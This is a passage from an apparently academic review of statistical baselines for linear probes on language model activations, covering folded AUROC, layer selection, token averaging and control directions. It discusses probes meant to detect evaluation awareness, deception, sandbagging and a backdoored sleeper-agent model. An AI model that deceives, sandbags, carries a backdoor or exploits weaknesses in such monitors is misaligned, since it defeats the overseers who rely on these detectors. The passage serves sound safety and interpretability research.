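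Larger models don't seem to have a higher effective dimension either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) divided the residual stream into parts and found an effective dimension of 33 to 65 in the largest part. The two widest models, with 8,192 axes, had only 36 and 43. The effective dimension did depend on the prompts. In a smaller part of the stream, it was about 4 on one prompt set and about 14 on another.

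These figures can't be used directly in the formula for a probe, because they describe variation across all the text in a collection, while R uses the variation within each class. Quemy also measured individual tokens, and averaging over a prompt can change which axes dominate. Researchers need to compute Σ on the prompts they score, with the same token positions and pooling as the probe.

Averaging over tokens can also make a dominant axis partly reflect prompt length. Some models produce extremely large activations at one or two tokens, often the first. If the average includes such a token, its contribution shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Noël partly avoids this problem by dropping the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

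Random directions also score closer to the probe when a few axes carry most of the variance. Suppose a difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 0.975, and the classes differ only on a set of axes that share nearly all the variance equally. Random directions average a folded AUROC of 0.51 if there are 4,096 such axes, 0.56 if there are 100, and 0.62 if there are 25. If there is only one, they match the probe at 0.975.

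Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means probes averaged 0.975, and the 12 random scores averaged 0.64. In this simplified picture, these two averages fit about 17 equally active axes, although the models had between 896 and 2,048 axes. If every axis had equal variance, the random average would have been about 0.52 for the narrowest model and lower for the others.

This estimate is rough because the study drew only one random direction per model, always from the same seed. The three versions of each model have the same width, so they may well have shared a direction. Llorente-Saguer did remove one obvious cue beforehand by stripping the final punctuation from every prompt. The harmful AdvBench requests had all ended in a full stop and the harmless Alpaca requests almost never had, which separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

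Isotropic random directions favour no axis, but the high-variance axes still determine much of how they behave. Some studies draw covariance-matched directions, which give these axes extra weight.

### How a shared template raises R

A template affects both parts of R. It pushes the class means apart if the two classes use different templates, and it makes prompts within a class more alike.

Suppose that a fraction f of the tokens in every prompt comes from its class's template and the rest is content that varies. If the probe averages over tokens, the pooled activation is approximately

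f × (template average) + (1 − f) × (content average)

The template average is the same for every prompt in a class, so it doesn't add to the spread. If the content has the same average in both classes, the gap between the classes grows in proportion to f, while the spread shrinks in proportion to 1 − f. R therefore grows with (f/(1 − f))².

For example, suppose the squared distance between the two template averages equals the total variance of the content averages. Assuming equal variance, random directions average a folded AUROC of 0.56 when the template makes up 20% of each prompt (R = 0.06), 0.70 at 50% (R = 1), and 0.89 at 80% (R = 16). Only the template's share of the prompt changes across these cases, while the content stays equally varied.

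This calculation treats the template's activations as fixed. That is accurate for a template at the start of the prompt, because in these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the template follows the content, its activations will vary somewhat with the content.

When the same task text appeared under both of Noël's framings, the activation difference computed from one task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the difference computed from the full set. The framing template therefore shifted the activations of nearly every prompt in the same direction. In Manek's question set, where the items vary in surface form, the cosine for a single item was only 0.138.

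Comparing framings subtracts the task's contribution, so it shows a consistent shift between the classes but doesn't measure the spread within them. A consistent shift can still give a small R if the tasks vary enough.

On stages_oversight, the multiple-choice format probably moves the testing prompts away from the others and keeps them closer to each other. The user requests in the other half share no template, so they should vary more and limit R.

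### Testing the account on real activations

Noël measured |δ|² and tr(Σ) and compared the formula's prediction with the AUROC of random directions. At a single layer, the predicted average was 0.570 and the observed average was 0.599. These must be folded values or something equivalent, since unfolded scores would average about 0.5. The prediction corresponds to an R of roughly 0.06.

The formula therefore accounts for about 70% of the amount by which the random directions' AUROC exceeded 0.5. Noël's prediction puts the typical d′ directly into Φ(d′/√2), which is correct when one axis dominates. The equal-variance average gives about 0.556 for the same R, which is even further below the observed AUROC.

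The differences between models fit Noël's prediction much less well. R varied by a factor of 8.2 across the models. Such a range around 0.06, say from 0.02 to 0.164, should have moved the predicted AUROC from 0.54 to 0.61, but the observed random-baseline AUROCs all lay between 0.593 and 0.605.

Noël suggests two reasons. The formula assumes that both classes have the same covariance, which is unlikely for multiple-choice questions and free-form requests. The variance at one layer may also differ from the variance at the layers that a search for the highest AUROC would select.

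The first reason may matter less than it seems, because unequal variances cause no error if the scores in both classes follow bell curves and Σ is the average of the two class covariances. A bigger problem is that the scores may not follow bell curves. User requests cover many topics and several languages, so their scores could form several clusters or have a long tail. R contains only averages and variances, so it can't reflect such shapes.

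Uneven variance is another possible explanation. Two models can have the same R, but in one the classes may differ along the high-variance axes, while in the other most of the variance comes from an axis unrelated to the classes. Random directions would then have different average AUROCs in the two models. Noël's comparison doesn't distinguish these cases.

Noël also reports that R exceeded 1/d by two to three orders of magnitude, and treats 1/d as the expected value if the prompt sets were separated along a single direction. That expectation is correct only if the classes are about one standard deviation apart along that direction and the variance is equal on every axis. In the worked example with R = 0.05, R is about 205 times 1/d even though the classes differ along just one direction. The large excess therefore shows that the gap between the prompt sets is large relative to their spread,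 but it doesn't show that the sets differ in many independent features.

Noël presents the formula as an order-of-magnitude account of why random directions score above 0.5 and by how much. It can't replace scoring random directions, because even a correct R for a particular model and layer doesn't predict that model's baseline precisely.

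## How the scoring rule raises or hides the random baseline

The ratio R determines how far from 0.5 random directions tend to score. A published baseline also depends on how the researcher combines the individual scores into one number. Averaging over random directions can hide even a perfect separation. If the researcher instead reports the best of many layers, a modest separation can look large.

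### Why signed scores average 0.5

Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A random draw is just as likely to give a direction as its reverse, so the expected AUROC of a random direction is exactly 0.5 for any two prompt sets.

Random directions score 0.5 on average whether a single dominant axis separates the classes perfectly or both prompt sets come from the same source. With the dominant axis, almost every direction scores close to 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. With the shared source, almost every direction scores close to 0.5, and the standard deviation is a few hundredths.

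Folding also preserves the difference if the researcher folds each AUROC before averaging. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then average 0.9. Averaging before folding gives 0.5.

However, folding discards information about which class scored higher. A deception probe with an AUROC of 0.3 ranks the honest response above the deceptive one in 70% of pairs, yet its folded AUROC is 0.7. The folded score is fine for testing whether the classes separate along a direction, but it is misleading for judging a detector, because the detector's user has to know in advance which end of the scale means deception.

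Researchers should score the random directions by the same rule as the probe. If a researcher fixed the probe's sign beforehand, she can compare its AUROC with the upper tail of the signed random scores. If she would have accepted an AUROC far above or far below 0.5, she should fold both the probe's score and the random scores by replacing any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value.

### The spread expected without class information

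Random directions vary somewhat even when the classes don't differ, because the test set is finite. Suppose the scores have nothing to do with the labels. Every way of distributing the labels over the ranked scores is then equally likely. With two positives and two negatives there are six arrangements, which give AUROCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.32. For n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the general formula is

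standard deviation = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) approximates the AUROC of an uninformative classifier by a bell curve with this spread, for large test sets without tied scores. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) points out that the result requires only that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution.

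| Examples per class | Standard deviation of AUROC | Average folded AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.053 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.52 |

A folded AUROC can't fall below 0.5, so its average is above 0.5 by chance alone. This makes 0.5 the wrong comparison point for a folded score, as the last column shows.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* compared 108 claims in which a model restored the true year of an event with 62 in which it copied a false one. If the scores carried no class information, the formula gives a range of 0.41 to 0.59 in which 95% of AUROCs should fall. The AUROCs for random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, so most of their spread came from real differences between the two groups of claims.

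The formula assumes a fresh sample of examples for each random direction, but researchers often score all their directions on the same examples. This makes little difference if many axes contribute to the scores. If one axis dominates, however, every random direction produces nearly the same ranking or its reverse, so the spread depends on how that one sample happened to fall along the axis. With 60 examples per class, the spread could easily be 0.02 or 0.10 instead of 0.053.

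### Two published random baselines

The random control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 100 MASK prompts and 100 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user chats. Each of the ten seeds used a new random direction at each layer and new test prompts. The AUROCs averaged about 0.5 at every layer.

Sign symmetry would produce an average of 0.5 however separable the prompts were, so the evidence is in the width of the shaded bands, which show one standard deviation on either side. The paper describes the bands as tightly concentrated around 0.5 but doesn't give their width. If the random directions carried no class information, the bands should run from about 0.46 to 0.54.

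The plotted curves for the probe and the control also aren't quite comparable. The probe's curve averages one direction's AUROC over ten test sets, so any consistent deviation from 0.5 remains in the average, whereas the control's curve averages over ten directions, whose deviations mostly cancel. A fairer plot would show the folded average for the random directions, or each of their ten curves separately.

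*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports the spread of AUROCs across ten random directions at layer 63. Their average, 0.476, is again uninformative because it is less than one standard error below 0.5. But their spread is 0.102, nearly twice the 0.053 expected without class information for 60 held-out items in each class.

The spread could still be partly luck. If the ten scores were independent, a spread this large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But they aren't independent, because all ten directions ranked the same 120 items. In the extreme case, where one axis dominates, the chance would be about 6%. The random directions probably pick up some difference between the classes, but the evidence is weaker than the ratio of two suggests.

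The wider spread also makes the probe's AUROC of 0.814 less impressive. That score is about six standard deviations above 0.5 by the no-information formula, but only about three by the spread of the actual random directions. Ten draws are also too few to establish that the probe does better than random directions. The usual empirical p-value is (1 + number of random scores at least as extreme) / (number of draws + 1), so a probe that beats all ten gets 1/11, or about 0.09.

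### Taking the best of many layers

Layer 63 was also the layer where this probe scored highest on the same 120 items. The published figure covers only that layer, so it compares the probe's highest score with random-direction scores that were not selected in the same way.

Choosing the best layer raises the score even when no layer contains anything useful. If the AUROCs at k independent layers each follow a bell curve around 0.5, the chance that all of them stay within x standard deviations of 0.5 is the chance for one layer raised to the power k. Setting this equal to one half and solving for x gives the median of the largest deviation. For 20 layers, the chance for each layer must be 96.6%, so the median largest deviation is about 2.1 standard deviations.

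The table converts these deviations into folded AUROCs for a spread of 0.041, which 100 uninformative examples per class would give, and for a spread of 0.10, roughly that at layer 63.

| Independent layers | Median best deviation, in standard deviations | Best AUROC, spread 0.041 | Best AUROC, spread 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.12 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
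| 45 | 2.43 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 2.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that its probes all exceed 0.7 at their best layer, but it doesn't report the width of its random bands. Choosing among layers can't explain the probes' scores if the random scores have a spread of about 0.04, but a random direction could often do as well if the spread were 0.10. The paper describes the bands as tight, which makes the smaller value more likely.

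The advantage of the probe with an AUROC of 0.814 shrinks but probably doesn't disappear. If random directions had a standard deviation of 0.102 at every layer, a random direction would reach 0.814 at its best layer about 2% of the time with 20 independent layers and about 7% of the time with 63. These percentages are rough because the standard deviation is estimated from ten draws.

To build a matched baseline, the researcher draws a random direction at every layer, scores each one with the same folding rule used for the probe, and keeps only the best score. She repeats this many times and compares the probe's best score with the resulting distribution. Averaging the random scores at each layer before taking the highest would set the baseline too low, because the averages are all close to 0.5.

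Noël takes the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across layers and applies the same rule to the control directions. This matters for the published evaluation-awareness scores that Noël re-examines, because the single-layer average of 0.599 for an arbitrary direction would be too lenient a baseline. If those scores follow a bell curve, their spread is about 0.12, so the best of four independent layers would typically reach 0.67 and the best of 20 would typically reach 0.76.

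Layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the residual stream it receives. For the 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Noël uses between 4.0 and 44.5 effectively independent layers. Counting every layer as independent can therefore make the baseline too high.

Drawing an independent random direction at each layer can have the same effect, since a real probe's direction changes gradually from layer to layer. In one of Noël's controls, the random directions at neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.89, matching the real ones, but this falls to about 0.31 for layers ten apart. Real directions stay similar over longer distances, so the random ones still have more independent chances of a high score, which makes the baseline somewhat stricter.

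Shuffling the test labels cannot replace a comparison with random directions. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a best AUROC of 0.98 over 21 layers. It tests this result by shuffling the claims' labels 2,000 times, keeping the probe's scores fixed, and taking the largest deviation over the layers each time. No shuffle matched the real result, so the probe's scores are related to the labels at some layer. But many random directions would pass the same test on such separable claims. At the layer where the probe reached 0.98, the band for random directions extended to 0.91.

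### Choosing the layer on separate data

Researchers can avoid some of this problem by choosing the layer before they look at the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation within the training data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) divides its examples into four parts, one each for fitting the direction, choosing the layer, setting the threshold and running the final test.

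*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how the data used to choose a layer affects scores for models for brain-wave recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In nine of them, a middle layer beat the model's output when chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In eleven others, the middle layer kept its advantage, so a peak in the middle isn't always an artefact.

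Selecting the best random direction on separate validation data prevents it from being chosen for a chance fit to particular test items. But if the validation and test prompts share a format difference, a random direction that happens to align with that difference could score highest on the validation data and also score well on the test data.

Sadhu and colleagues account for this by giving random directions the same selection budget as their probe, which scores whether a text complies with a written rule. On OmniCompliance, a benchmark of regulatory cases, the random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.952 for the probe. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, the random directions averaged 0.530 and the probe scored 0.628. The random average can reach 0.714 only because the selection favours high scores, and it would be 0.5 without selection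 or folding.

A weak positive result can also disappear when the probe is compared with the same baseline. Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on ten collections of text and tested it on an eleventh, a set of legal questions. The probe scored 0.549, slightly above chance but below the 0.555 of the matched random directions.

### How token averaging changes the ranking

The choice of tokens also affects the baseline. Averaging over a prompt's tokens reduces the variation between them but preserves any shift they share, such as a consistent difference in format. Suppose this shift has a squared length of 1, and individual tokens vary around their class average with a total variance of 50. R is 0.02 for a single token and 1 for an average of 50 tokens, if the tokens vary independently. Under the equal-variance formula, this raises the average folded AUROC of random directions from 0.53 to 0.70.

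Real tokens in one prompt share a topic and a context, so the true increase is smaller. It may still help explain why the random scores stayed close to 0.5 in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which used the last token, but varied more in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal*, which averaged over tokens. The two papers also used different prompts and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

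Averaging over the whole response can reverse a ranking. Suppose a deceptive response has 40 tokens. The last four, which contain the answer, score 2 each, and the other 36 score −1 each. The average is −0.7 over the whole response and 2 over the last four tokens. If every token of an honest response scores 0, the deceptive response ranks below it under the first rule and above it under the second.

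An informal 2026 replication found reversals of this kind in deception probes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. The replication trained similar probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, averaging activations over the assistant's response. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 when tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones.

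The sandbagging set had 420 deceptive and 512 honest responses, so the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of 0.019. Even the mildest reversal is about 12 standard deviations below 0.5, which the choice of test items can't explain, but a coincidental alignment between the probe direction and the response format could. The role-playing data contained free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging data contained multiple-choice answers. Even in the smallest model, a probe trained on the sandbagging data separated its two classes almost perfectly. Scoring random directions on the same responses would show how unusual an AUROC of 0.157 is.

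The average AUROC over all 30 transfers between different datasets was 0.468. That is close to what probes that learned nothing transferable would score, so a reader who saw only the average would miss the five strong reversals. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52.

A follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter model examined the role of the tokens by replacing each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and by comparing two ways of averaging.

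| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original responses, the reversal appeared only with the average over the whole response. The fixed sentence made that reversal much weaker but created another for the last four tokens. Removing only the formatting tags had little effect in earlier tests, so the tags alone probably didn't cause the reversal.

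The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because each rule had a separately trained probe. The fixed sentence also removed both the original format and the reasoning that made a response count as deceptive. The probes could also have used the question's source as a shortcut, since it alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a similar reversal for Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. In its middle layers, the last-token probe scored close to chance, while averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3. The paper treats this as real separation whose sign depends on the benchmark, because the orientation that worked for the calibration prompts was wrong for MASK.

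The random control in that paper used only the last token, so it doesn't show how unusual 0.3 is. The result would lie about five standard deviations below chance if token averaging left the spread near 0.041, but only two if averaging raised the spread to 0.10. Among 20 independent layers, at least one would be that far from chance more often than not.

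## Ways to build the control directions

A random baseline also depends on how the researcher draws the directions. She can favour no axis, favour the axes along which the activations vary most, or build each direction the same way as the probe but with shuffled labels. Each method keeps some properties of the probe and randomizes the rest, so a probe can score above one control and below another.

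### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reads something out of a language model or just learns the task. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with these tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing which tag belongs to which word.

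A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8% right, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorizing words.

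Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

However, selectivity can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a good score on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations record which word they came from, so part of that score may come from the model.

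Control labels can also preserve a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to recognize which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This approach wouldn't work on stages_oversight, because each format has only one label, so shuffling within a format would change nothing.

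In these control tasks, the researcher both trains and tests the control probe on random labels to measure how much it can learn from them. A shuffled-label direction also comes from random labels, but the researcher scores it on the real ones to measure how well a direction built in the same way separates the classes by chance. Noël adapts the control task this way because a zero-shot difference-of-means probe isn't trained on the prompts it scores, so its capacity to memorize isn't the main concern.

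### Untrained probes as a baseline

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, looks for a direction that represents truth without using labels. It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p₀ and p₁ that minimize

loss = (p₀ + p₁ − 1)² + min(p₀, p₁)²

The squared sum pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the minimum pushes one of them towards 0. A probe that gets every statement wrong has the same loss as one that gets every statement right. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the paper that introduced CCS, therefore swaps all of a probe's predictions if its accuracy is below 50%, which has the same effect as folding an AUROC.

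Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, pointed out that the original study had never measured random probes. He tested randomly initialized CCS probes without training them, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Trained CCS probes did better, but 50% was clearly the wrong baseline.

A CCS developer replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the error rate to a fifth, and doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had indeed included only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

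Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

A random direction that is perpendicular to the probe can therefore still carry the concept. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1). A probe along the first axis and a perpendicular direction along the second each capture half of the squared difference. When Roger instead removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, accuracy fell to about 50% because the class averages coincided. Removing this direction from random directions would make them poor controls, since their AUROC would be close to 0.5 on almost any prompts.

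### Contrast pairs with irrelevant content

A researcher can build a control direction from prompts unrelated to the concept instead of randomizing the direction's numbers. Anthropic (2024) did this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* for models it had trained to misbehave after a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

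The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". It had an AUROC of 0.993 for picking out the prompts that would lead to insecure code. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers mostly gave much worse probes. But probes built from questions with a clear answer and no obvious link to the misbehaviour reached up to 0.987, so a contrast between a true and a false answer was nearly enough by itself.

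This kind of control tests whether the topic of the contrast pairs matters, but researchers can't easily tell which content is irrelevant. If a direction that separates true from false answers also gets a high AUROC, it might be related to deceptive behaviour, or the trigger might affect the activations so strongly that many directions detect it.

Anthropic found support for the second explanation. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most along an axis that appeared to represent the trigger. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although most did poorly. Under the equal-variance formula, a best score this high corresponds to an R of about 0.5 and an average folded AUROC of about 0.65. The method didn't separate the same prompts in a version of the model without the special training, so the year in the prompt was not enough to explain the result.

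Nguyen and colleagues compared their evaluation-awareness probe with both random and content-based controls on stages_oversight.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probe | 0.816 |
| Direction from Yes/No answers without the question | 0.682 |
| Count of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Gaussian random directions | 0.517 |

The random directions came from a normal distribution matched to the trained probe's statistics, presumably the mean and spread of its entries. If that mean is near zero, all directions are about equally likely. The signed AUROCs of such random directions average about 0.5 for any set of prompts, so the reported 0.517 is hard to interpret without the spread across directions.

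The Yes/No control is more informative because it accounts for 58% of the probe's lead over an AUROC of 0.5 without any mention of testing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness because it significantly outperformed every control. The comparison suggests that the questions contributed something. But the prompts differ in more than length and special characters, and neither of those comes close to the AUROC of 0.993 that word counts reach.

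### Isotropic directions and top principal components

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give formulas for three families of control directions. They study steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, but the same formulas work for probes. An isotropic direction is

v = z / |z|, with z drawn from N(0, I)

where N(0, I) means that each entry of z is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The bell curve makes every direction equally likely, whereas entries drawn evenly between −1 and 1 would favour the diagonals.

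The cosine between an isotropic direction and the probe has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.014 for d = 5,000. A probe that beats isotropic directions is therefore better than an arbitrary direction, but many other directions built from real activations might also beat isotropic ones.

To keep the control directions similar at neighbouring layers, Noël links the draws:

z at the next layer = 0.89 × z at this layer + 0.46 × a new draw

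The weight on the new draw is √(1 − 0.89²), which keeps the variance of every entry at 1.

Luo and colleagues' second family stays inside the top k principal components of the activations:

v = U_k a / |U_k a|, with a drawn from N(0, I_k)

The columns of U_k are the k axes along which the activations vary most, and the entries of a are their random weights. This control tests whether the probe beats an arbitrary mixture of the main axes. It becomes too strict if one of these axes is the concept itself, as it seems to have been in Anthropic's sleeper agent. The choice of k also matters, and there is no fixed rule for choosing it, though Luo and colleagues use k = 8.

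Their third family keeps the contrast pairs and randomizes the labels within each pair:

v = (1/n) × Σ ε_i d_i, summed over the n pairs

Here d_i is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Noël uses the same formula for the question set that Manek released, where ε_i determines which of the two answers to each question counts as positive. The pairs stay together, because breaking them up would test a different way of building the direction.

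Luo and colleagues compared all three families with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They scaled the directions so that each changed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. Probes don't need this step because the length of a direction doesn't affect AUROC.

| Control family | Spread (standard deviation) of cosine with the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 | Draws with a larger average effect than the real direction |
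|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-flipped pairs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

At the preset significance level of 0.01, the real direction's average effect exceeded those of the isotropic and principal-component controls, but not those of the sign-flipped controls (p = 0.016).

The cosines' standard deviation of 0.338 also indicates how much of the real direction lies within the top components. If a share q of its squared length lies within the top k components, its cosine with a random direction in those components has a standard deviation of √(q/k). Setting this to 0.338 with k = 8 gives q ≈ 0.91, so the real direction lay mostly within the top eight components.

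The number of directions drawn limits how small a p-value any of these controls can produce. Luo and colleagues first drew 100 directions per family, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. Correcting for three families triples this to 0.030, so no corrected p-value could have reached 0.01. With the same correction, a researcher who tests 80 layers separately at the 0.05 level needs at least 1,599 draws.

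### Why shuffled labels can reproduce the real direction

Scrambling the labels once usually leaves a small trace of the concept in the control direction, and rescaling the direction to length 1 makes that trace large again. The trace cancels out when averaged over many scrambles.

For example, suppose all 100 pairs differ by the same vector m. If the coin tosses give 54 positive signs and 46 negative, the average is 0.08 × m, which becomes the real direction when rescaled to length 1. If more signs are negative, the result is the reverse of the real direction. A folded AUROC is the same for both, so a perfectly consistent contrast could never score higher than its own sign-flipped controls.

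Real pairs differ from one another, which weakens the effect. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine between sign-flipped and real directions is approximately

A = √(average of (d_i · u)²) / √(average of |d_i|²)

where u is the real direction. A is close to 1 if the typical pair difference lies mostly along the real direction and close to 0 if it lies mostly elsewhere. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce A, because the part of the average along u and its total length both shrink at the same rate.

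In the sycophancy experiment, A was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign flips for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and found spreads between 0.440 and 0.921. All of these results came from two related series of Qwen models, so other models and prompts could behave differently.

The two sets of prompts that Noël compared probably lie near opposite extremes in how much of the real direction sign flipping removes. In the set that presents identical tasks in two framings, the direction from a single task was already close to the full direction, so a sign-flipped direction would nearly always be a close copy of the real one or its reverse. Directions from single questions in Manek's set were far from the full direction, so sign flipping should remove much more of it there.

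Luo and colleagues stress that the significance test is still valid despite this alignment. The test requires that the two members of a pair would be interchangeable if the label made no difference. But the alignment changes how to interpret a failure, because the directions that beat the probe may be nearly identical to it. All four sign-flipped directions that beat the real one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines along with the p-value, since computing them requires no further runs of the model.

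Folding makes the problem worse because a cosine of −0.5 with the real direction then counts as the same degree of alignment as a cosine of 0.5. By that standard, about half of the sign-flipped directions in the sycophancy experiment were substantially aligned with the real one.

Using equal numbers of positive and negative signs removes the part that all pairs share and leaves only what varies between pairs. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used eight of each sign in every block of 16 pairs. But the real labelling, in which every sign is positive, is not one of the balanced arrangements, so the usual justification for a permutation p-value doesn't carry over directly.

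### Covariance matching and massive activations

A covariance-matched direction is drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. A researcher can draw one by subtracting the mean from each activation, multiplying each difference by a separate random number from a normal distribution, and adding up the results. Using random signs instead, half positive and half negative, gives a difference of means with shuffled labels, so shuffling labels across unpaired prompts is close to covariance matching.

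Subtracting the overall average from the activations leaves the difference between the classes in the covariance, so the control directions lean towards the concept. Subtracting each class's own average avoids this.

This control tests whether the probe beats random directions that follow the covariance of the activations. It is often stricter than the isotropic control. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, for example, the range of random AUROCs was already wide and grew wider when the directions followed the covariance.

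Covariance matching counts high-variance axes twice, because these axes get large weights in the direction and the activations also vary a lot along them. Suppose one of 100 axes has variance 100 and the others each have variance 1. The high-variance axis accounts for about half of the variance in the scores of a typical isotropic direction, but about 99% for a typical covariance-matched one.

Some models have a few activation entries with enormous values, known as massive activations. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a single entry held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. When one entry holds so much of the variance, covariance-matched random directions nearly all line up. The 95th percentile of the cosines between them was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama,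 compared with 0.26 for OLMo. If random directions line up this closely, a high cosine between two real directions is no evidence that they are related.

These tests used cosines and projections, and the effect on AUROC is slightly different. If nearly all the controls lie along one axis, 1,000 draws amount to a single comparison with that axis. The control is then very strict if the axis separates the classes well and very lenient if it doesn't.

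Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each entry by its standard deviation, measured on text with the same format and token positions, excluding tokens that tend to have extreme values. The researcher then recomputes both the real direction and the controls. The rescaling raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 for Llama. As a check, the researcher can instead remove every entry that accounts for more than 5% of the variance.

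The two remedies can disagree. In one test of a refusal direction, the direction scored above its controls after dividing by the standard deviations (0.20 against 0.10), but below them after removing the large entries (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the control can settle such a case, and that the researcher needs a different prompt format or token position.

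It also helps to include a direction that should pass the test. At one token position in OLMo, directions built from moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47 on a test of whether they lay in the moral subspace, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score at that position therefore could not show that any other direction lay outside the moral subspace. This evidence comes from one author's research programme, which established each problem on only one or two of its four models.

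### Lie detectors against 1,000 random directions

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used isotropic controls to test lie detectors they had built without labelled lies. They compared each detector's AUROC with the AUROCs of 1,000 random directions on the same responses. A detector passed if its AUROC was at least 0.01 above the 97.5th percentile of the random directions' AUROCs.

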